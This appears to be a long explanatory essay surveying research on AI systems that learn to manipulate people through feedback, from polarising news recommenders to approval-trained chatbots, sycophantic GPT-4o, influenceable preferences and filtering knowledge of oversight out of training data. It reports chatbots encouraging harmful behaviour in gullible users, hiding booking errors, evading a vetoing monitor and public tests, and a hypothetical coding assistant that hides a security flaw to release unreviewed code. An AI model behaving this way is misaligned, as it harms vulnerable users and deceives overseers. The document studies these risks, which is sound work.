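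The trained system used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to test left-wing users' tastes. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user centrist articles because it could not polarise that user.

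A much simpler policy, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck to the most successful source, earned about as much reward. User tampering therefore added little, yet the researchers found that training produced it repeatedly. They had written the polarising effect into the simulation, so their result shows that a learner can find and use such an effect, but it is not evidence that real recommenders polarise people.

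Recommenders that learn directly from users' behaviour are already in service, including the video recommender described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). In live tests, training on users' feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a learned reward model. The report argues that real feedback reduces reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, because the feedback reflects what users prefer. This protects against errors in the reward model but not against user tampering, because users whose tastes the system has changed still click on what they now prefer. The published gains don't show whether the system changed anyone's tastes.

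### Chatbots trained for approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same thing happens to language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model had conversations of one or two turns with users simulated by language models. The researchers converted the users' reactions into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, then trained the model to produce more of what users liked and less of what they disliked. The model learned only from the users' approval.

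| Situation | What won approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a temptation, such as drug use | Support for what the user already wants | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
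| A user's political question reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree even with extreme opinions |

Before this training, the model behaved well, apart from some poor advice to undecided users and a tendency to agree with people's politics. Harmful behaviour emerged reliably in all four situations within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed this behaviour.

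The researchers had assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour. This was especially unrealistic in the conversations about temptation, so they made only some users susceptible. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could also do this when the notes didn't call anyone gullible.

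An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of good advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while among susceptible users the figures are 50% and 90%.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 50% = 69.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6% |
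| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90% = 70.4% |

A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart loses no approval by exploiting the smaller one. A developer who tracks average approval will see it rise by less than one percentage point.

### Why the safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, as much as 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the conversations about temptation, but it improved the model's scores on public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

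They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several versions, including a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles and a five-point scale. Vetoes often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking task, vetoes stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This was harder for the vetoing model to detect. Even when vetoes removed most of the openly harmful conversations, the chatbot could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

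Public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change after training models on user approval. When only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the trained model scored no differently from the original. These tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

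The researchers also asked one of the trained models to reason in writing before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But it suggests that a monitor looking for openly hostile plans would miss most of these cases.

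### What simulated approval can show about real people

The experiments show that a chatbot can learn through ordinary training to exploit a weakness in its source of feedback, and to do so with only a few people. They can't show how many real people have such weaknesses or how those people would respond to the chatbot's advice. In the task with undecided users, a harmful choice led to a good experience and better ratings, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Simulated users also tend to be easier to please than real ones, so the experiments may exaggerate how quickly the behaviour would appear.

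Williams and colleagues reply that the argument holds even if only a small minority of people reward bad behaviour. They also cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were not ordinary users, and the models had no personal information about them to exploit. Testing the more harmful behaviour on real people would be costly and ethically difficult.

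The models are also old and small by current standards. The researchers expected longer conversations to allow more effective manipulation, but when they trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The study therefore doesn't show what a stronger training method would produce.

### What happened when companies trained on user feedback

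Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on heart reactions from real users. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so they trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and a larger weight by 28%.

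Both versions scored lower than the original on automated measures of helpfulness and safety, although helpfulness fell only slightly with the small weight. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful. When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot started adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use a heart to end a conversation. The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give them a heart. This is reward hacking with real users, but the added goodbyes are much less harmful than encouraging drug use.

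*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot, reaches a more cautious conclusion. Its developers found that users often ignore a clarifying question and then give a thumbs up to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs up scores long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and this rewards flattery. After an experiment failed, the developers stopped using these predictions as a direct reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

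The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

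The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as wrong. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

It is hard to say how much of this the user ratings caused, because OpenAI had combined several changes, including one to how the model used memories of earlier conversations. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to its early assessment, user feedback probably amplified the problem. OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people.

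*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It looks for exchanges that could distort someone's view of reality, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief that others are persecuting them. Severe potential for distorting reality was more common than the other two severe risks, but it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

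In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs up more often than average. Williams and colleagues had to assume this kind of feedback in their simulations. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, not harm itself, and people who rate conversations may differ from other users. We also can't tell from the conversations whether training on ratings caused the behaviour. Some people may simply want to hand over decisions.

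A learned reward can favour such answers, as users do. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to disempower the user. None of these four reports shows that a deployed chatbot learned to pick out vulnerable people, as the simulated one did.

### When the AI can change what people want

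After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but satisfaction is an unreliable target if the system can change what satisfies people.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this by adding the person's preferences θ to the transition function:

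```
T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward for a step, judged by preferences θ:  R_θ(s, a, s′)
```

Here θ covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and moods. The AI's action a can change the person as well as the world, so the same event can earn a different reward after the person changes.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the AI with one that does nothing. A policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of the different ways their preferences could develop. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. Influence in this sense isn't necessarily bad, since a good teacher or therapist also changes how people judge things.

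In one paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially objects, so the AI loses 100 points for the first one. But it also turns him into a believer, and the AI gains 100 points for each later one. An AI that maximises Bob's approval at each moment therefore comes out ahead if it shows him the theories for three or more steps. The original Bob would want the AI never to show him any, but the converted Bob would want it to continue. The numbers could be identical if the AI had introduced Bob to exercise, which he hated and then came to love, yet few people would object to that, so the mathematics alone can't determine which Bob's preferences the AI should follow.

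Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that designers might choose.

| Preferences that judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at that moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Their preferences at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Their preferences at the start | Can prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| The preferences they would have had without the AI | Rules out improvement, and can still reward influence |
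| Current preferences, with influence forbidden | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Current preferences, counting only the next step | Still allows quick influence, and limits what the AI can do |
| Preferences that the designer considers right | Requires a value judgment, and can still reward influence |
| All possible preferences, none of which may be worse off than with an inactive AI | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

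Recommenders that maximise clicks come closest to the objective in the first row. The usual way to train chatbots on human ratings resembles the one in the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Using the person's original preferences seems safer, because the AI gains nothing by changing the standard it is judged by. But it can still change the person as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapted another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

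A longer planning horizon lets the AI learn forms of influence that take many steps. It also gives the AI more time to make up for reward it gives up early on, as with the news app. Carroll and colleagues prove the second effect for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way switch between them. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, then with a long enough horizon, every optimal policy causes the switch.

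But a longer horizon can also discourage influence that backfires later. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the user trust the site less tomorrow. A system that counts only today's click will keep using such headlines, while one that looks further ahead may stop. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Similarly, OpenAI's plan to weigh long-term satisfaction could reduce flattery that users soon tire of. But it could also reward slower changes, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, if dependent users reported being satisfied.

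The examples are deliberately small, and the analysis assumes that designers know all of a person's possible preferences and how they change. Real designers would have to learn both. It can also be hard to define an inactive AI, for example on a news site that has to show its articles in some order.

### Do assistance games remove the reason to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception because reward depends on the person's true goal. The argument is sound for the game as they define it, where the goal θ is fixed at the start and the assistant cannot change it.

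A real assistant has to learn the goal from people while it acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother would recommend banking, worth 10 points to the child, and the father would recommend medicine, worth 1. A child who wants to maximise reward asks the mother, and so chooses the goal while appearing to learn it.

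A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. An agent can still manipulate a process that isn't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. Either way, the goal is a white victory half the time and a black victory half the time, so the average is unchanged. But the agent will choose to be rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

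The stronger condition requires the goal to depend only on facts that the agent can discover but not alter. If both parents always agreed, asking either one would reveal the answer. An assistance game with a fixed goal meets this condition if the assistant interprets people's behaviour correctly. If people's goals can change and the assistant serves whatever they currently want, the problem of Bob and the conspiracy theories returns.

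To interpret people's reactions correctly, an assistant needs an accurate human model, which Laidlaw and colleagues also call essential. An assistant whose model ignores what users can't see, as in the earlier example of the hacked restaurant booking, can mislead people and learn the wrong lesson even if it has no incentive to deceive.

The argument also depends on who measures success. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues propose giving a simulated user a written task and having another language model judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user, but it could still get reward by fooling the judge or exploiting anything the task description left out. They claim only that this version would create "less incentive for deception". For programming tasks, hidden tests of the code would be harder to cheat. If a company later trained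 the assistant on real users' ratings, the original incentive would return.

Even an assistant that shares a person's goal may have a reason to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither side sees everything. It defines interference as choosing an action that leaves the person with less information than another action with the same practical effects would.

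Some of their results support the case for assistance games. In one example, an assistant tries to install software, but the installation fails half the time. Running an experiment then gains 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. A person who doesn't know whether the installation worked should not run the experiment, since it would lose half a point on average. The best assistant turns on error messages, so the person runs the experiment only when it will succeed and gains half a point on average. Training on ratings, by contrast, can reward an assistant for hiding such errors.

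But in other examples the best assistant interferes with what the person sees. If it knows which software versions will work but can't tell the person, it helps by hiding the others from the list. It may also make a choice between two similar computers look like a choice between different types, to learn which type the person prefers. The assistant has neither reason to interfere if it and the person can communicate freely. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this removes the problem in practice, because communication takes time and people and machines can misunderstand each other.

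Whether interference deceives someone can depend on whether they know the assistant's policy. A person who knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions learns something true from the shortened list, but someone who doesn't know this may form a false belief.

An assistant may withhold information because of how it models the person. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a program. The worse one is worth 0 points, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the person values that setting at 4 on average. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they choose correctly 98% of the time with the summary and earn 3.93 points on average. With the manual, they choose correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time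 when it is 1, and earn 3.86 points on average. An assistant that uses this model will hide the manual. But a careful reader would earn 4 points on average with either text, so if the model underestimates such a person, hiding the manual gains nothing and leaves them less informed.

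## Would AI that does not model people be safer?

A chatbot that gives bad advice only to gullible users must be able to tell who is gullible, and an assistant can gain from hiding a manual only if it predicts what the reader would do with it. Developers could respond by making human models more accurate or by trying to do without them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers have neglected the second option.

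Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They write about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work, rather than programs that drive cars or play *Overcooked*. They use "human model" broadly enough to include a program that predicts which outcomes people will approve of.

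### Checking work that people will judge

In Kumar and Garrabrant's main example, an AI system designs the public transport network of a new city. Its developers aren't sure the system is safe, so they first run it on data from made-up cities. The designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. According to Kumar and Garrabrant, how much the developers should trust these results depends on whether the system models people.

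Developers can check a design only with their own judgement, and some bad designs will look good to them. A system that can predict their judgement can find these designs, and will tend to if a design that looks good is easier to produce than one that is good. Their approval is then weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who practises on past exams instead of learning the subject.

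Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers approve 90% of good designs.

| System | Share of its designs that are good | Share of its bad designs that reviewers approve | Share of approved designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Human model | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| No human model, and little idea of what passengers need | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The first two rows illustrate the argument, and the third shows how it can fail. A system that knows little about people may produce so few good designs that approval is weaker evidence of a good design than before, even though the system can't fool anyone on purpose.

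The argument also assumes a system that can find flaws its reviewers will miss. Language models trained on human feedback already do this to some extent. Leaving out human models would not remove the problem completely, because developers who reject bad-looking designs, adjust the program and try again also select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection weaker, because developers repeat the cycle far less often than a training algorithm does.

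### Why a bug could do more damage

Their next argument concerns programming errors. A bug can unexpectedly change how a system's knowledge affects its behavior. If the system knows a lot about what people value, some of the possible results are much worse. Human models therefore make the worst outcomes more likely, even if they don't make bugs more common.

If a bug reversed the sign of an AI system's objective, one built to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, but one built to satisfy human preferences would pursue whatever people most want to prevent. A bug might also lead a system to hide its activities or breach security, which is easier with a good psychological model of the people in charge. And if a system's objective includes people's welfare but its security is poor, someone could control it by threatening to harm people.

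Most of these scenarios assume a system powerful enough to act on a large scale while people try to stop it. Manipulation requires much less capability, and even the small chatbots in the previous section learned it.

However, a system can learn to manipulate people without a human model, as the news app did by trial and error. To avoid this, developers would have to both leave out any predictor of people's reactions and stop training the system on those reactions.

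Kumar and Garrabrant give two more speculative reasons. One is that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such computations "mind crime". This concern assumes that a computation can have feelings and that the system's models become detailed enough to have them. Useful prediction doesn't always need that much detail, since even the tiny CORE model predicted many laboratory choices well.

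The other reason is that people pursue goals, so a program that searches for good ways to predict them may end up with a component that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

### Can useful work leave people out?

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves raise several objections to avoiding human models. A transport network is for people, so it is hard to describe the task of designing one without telling the system something about them. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. A system without human models can't work out what someone meant by vague instructions, so it needs exact ones, which usually leave out something people care about. If a system solves a problem unrelated to people, such as proving a theorem, someone still has to turn the result into something that benefits people.

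Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, put the objection in terms of information. Users want very few of the things an AI system could do. Each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities, so ten bits leave about one in a thousand. A general rule, such as preferring plans with few side effects, provides only a few bits. A system with enough of this information to be very useful already understands people well. Shah concluded that avoiding human models means accepting worse performance, and that developers could realistically do so only if they coordinate closely or one of them is far ahead of the rest.

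Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a similar idea, an AI that may model minds only in ways its developers have approved but can still become very good at understanding materials and technology. To enforce the restriction, developers might have to detect every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model anything people partly affect. A commenter on the same page doubts that anyone would give up so much ability for safety, and adds that if an AI system becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something must already be badly wrong with it.

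### Two risks that pull in opposite directions

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question in a recorded conversation about two years after the 2019 post. They agreed that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, and that some tasks encourage more human modelling than others. Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. People who can look inside a system might learn to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but it would be much harder to tell an honest attempt to understand people from an attempt to manipulate them. A ban on all reasoning about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone. This partly answers the sceptical reply, because the ban would help overseers notice that something is wrong.

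But a system also learns about people from its overseers' feedback. Shah first argued that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and later accepted that the type of feedback matters too. Overseers reveal little if they only mark answers right or wrong. If they also judge the reasoning behind each answer, they show the system how people think and what they find convincing. Shah guessed that such feedback might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, a number he said he had made up, but would add only about 1% to a sales system's.

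If developers give feedback on a system's reasoning, the system learns more about them, which could help it manipulate them. If they don't, the system has to discover how to reason by itself, perhaps through a process like evolution, and people may not be able to follow its reasoning.

Garrabrant was unsure which risk was greater and wanted research on both because he had little confidence in any existing plan. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought the human-feedback approach was over a hundred times more likely to work.

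Shah also thought the answer depends on how capable the system is. A system that knows only science might be safer while it is somewhat more capable than humans, but far beyond that level, Shah found it more frightening than a system trained with human feedback. If it had goals, it might seek more resources and so have a reason to learn about the world and the people in it. It could learn quickly, and nobody would have trained it to do what people want. Garrabrant agreed that keeping a system ignorant of people could only be a temporary measure.

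### The case for better human models

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes 29 areas of research that might reduce the risk of human extinction. Several involve better human models. One of these is a theory of what a person or machine can work out with limited computing resources.

Their example is a law student who fails an exam. A student who reads slowly and has a poor memory probably failed for lack of ability, while one who reads fast and remembers everything more likely lacked interest. An AI system that can't tell these cases apart will misread people's goals.

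Such a theory could also improve the audits that Kumar and Garrabrant worry about. If developers knew the minimum that overseers would reliably notice and the maximum that a system could devise, they could work out how much oversight the system needs. But no satisfactory theory exists. Under standard probability theory, a reasoner must give two logically equivalent statements the same probability, although discovering the equivalence can take an enormous amount of computation. Garrabrant and others proposed a more realistic model of a limited reasoner in 2016, but it sets no upper limit on what the reasoner can do.

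Critch and Krueger warn that this research could be misused. Someone with a detailed model of a person can work out what that person would have to see or hear to believe something false. Even a system that could deceive only a few people might trick its developers into releasing it too early. Critch and Krueger propose taking precautions rather than avoiding the research, such as using preference-learning methods only in systems designed to act on the preferences they learn.

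That last step is difficult, because a system can model what people want without having it as a goal. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a house of cards because it would lack the information that people value such things. Language models now have that information. But developers set a model's goal through human feedback, and they have no reliable way to replace that goal with the model's existing information about people's wishes.

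In one of Dragan's examples, a programming assistant gets good feedback whenever developers put its code into use, so it learns to get as much code into use as possible, which is not quite what they want. When they later let it run experiments with less supervision, its best strategy is to insert a security flaw that will let it release code without review. If it knows that the developers would object, it has a reason to hide the flaw, but if it believed that they wanted as much code as possible, it would have no reason to hide it, and they could correct the assistant.

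The example supports part of the argument for avoiding human models, because a wrong goal is easier to notice in a system that can't predict that people would object to it. The example also depends on the system pursuing its goal competently in a situation unlike its training, which Dragan considers a crucial assumption.

Dragan sees more promise in using the model's knowledge, for instance by asking it what people would want. In 2024, the answers were still unreliable. When asked whether it would make people merely believe they were happy, a model answered yes, but it answered no when it also had to explain its answer.

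### Can developers still leave people out?

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI system trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Developers of the leading general-purpose systems have chosen to train on human text. A language model learns by predicting what people wrote, which teaches it a lot about people. Llama, for example, could already predict choices in psychology experiments fairly well before the extra training that produced Centaur.

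Narrow systems can still largely avoid modeling people. Shah gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and Garrabrant mentioned programs that play Go. Such systems can do valuable work while learning very little about people. But Shah doubted that a system could learn to reason well about science in general without learning from humans. The most general scientific reasoners today are language models, which is consistent with that doubt.

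Developers of general systems could instead try to remove some of a model's knowledge. Recent experiments have tested removing knowledge of biology and medicine, but not knowledge of people.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter dropped about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering left the models with little knowledge of the topic and no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text and did so over ten times better than models with safeguards added after training.

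In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model was only as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

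The token-filtered model could still recognise medical questions, and after training to refuse them, it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model. A system may therefore be able to learn to avoid a subject without understanding it.

Removing knowledge after training works less well than filtering it out of the training data. Rathi and Radford tested a leading removal method, which scrambles a model's internal representation of a topic. Retraining then restored the model's medical ability with about one thirteenth of the text that their most thoroughly filtered model needed. Anthropic, which has filtered information about weapons out of training data, also reports that removing such knowledge later can leave some of it in place or harm other abilities.

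These methods may not work for knowledge of people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge of people is spread through almost everything they write, so removing every book on psychology would still leave much of it in the data. For example, physics textbooks explain points that readers are likely to misunderstand, and a complaint about a faulty printer shows what makes people angry.

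A model can also learn about people while it is in use. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information if it appeared in their prompt, and a chatbot likewise learns a lot about its user from a conversation. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) proposes having a weaker, trusted AI system delete identifying or compromising details about employees from a stronger system's memory, to make blackmail and personalised persuasion harder.

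Filtering out knowledge of how people oversee AI may be more realistic. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning or setting up situations that tempt it to misbehave. The model would keep its general knowledge of people but have less information about how its developers check its work, which would make their audits more independent. They expect their results to extend to such text but have not tested this. They also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn from the few examples that get through the filter, or find the information with a search tool.
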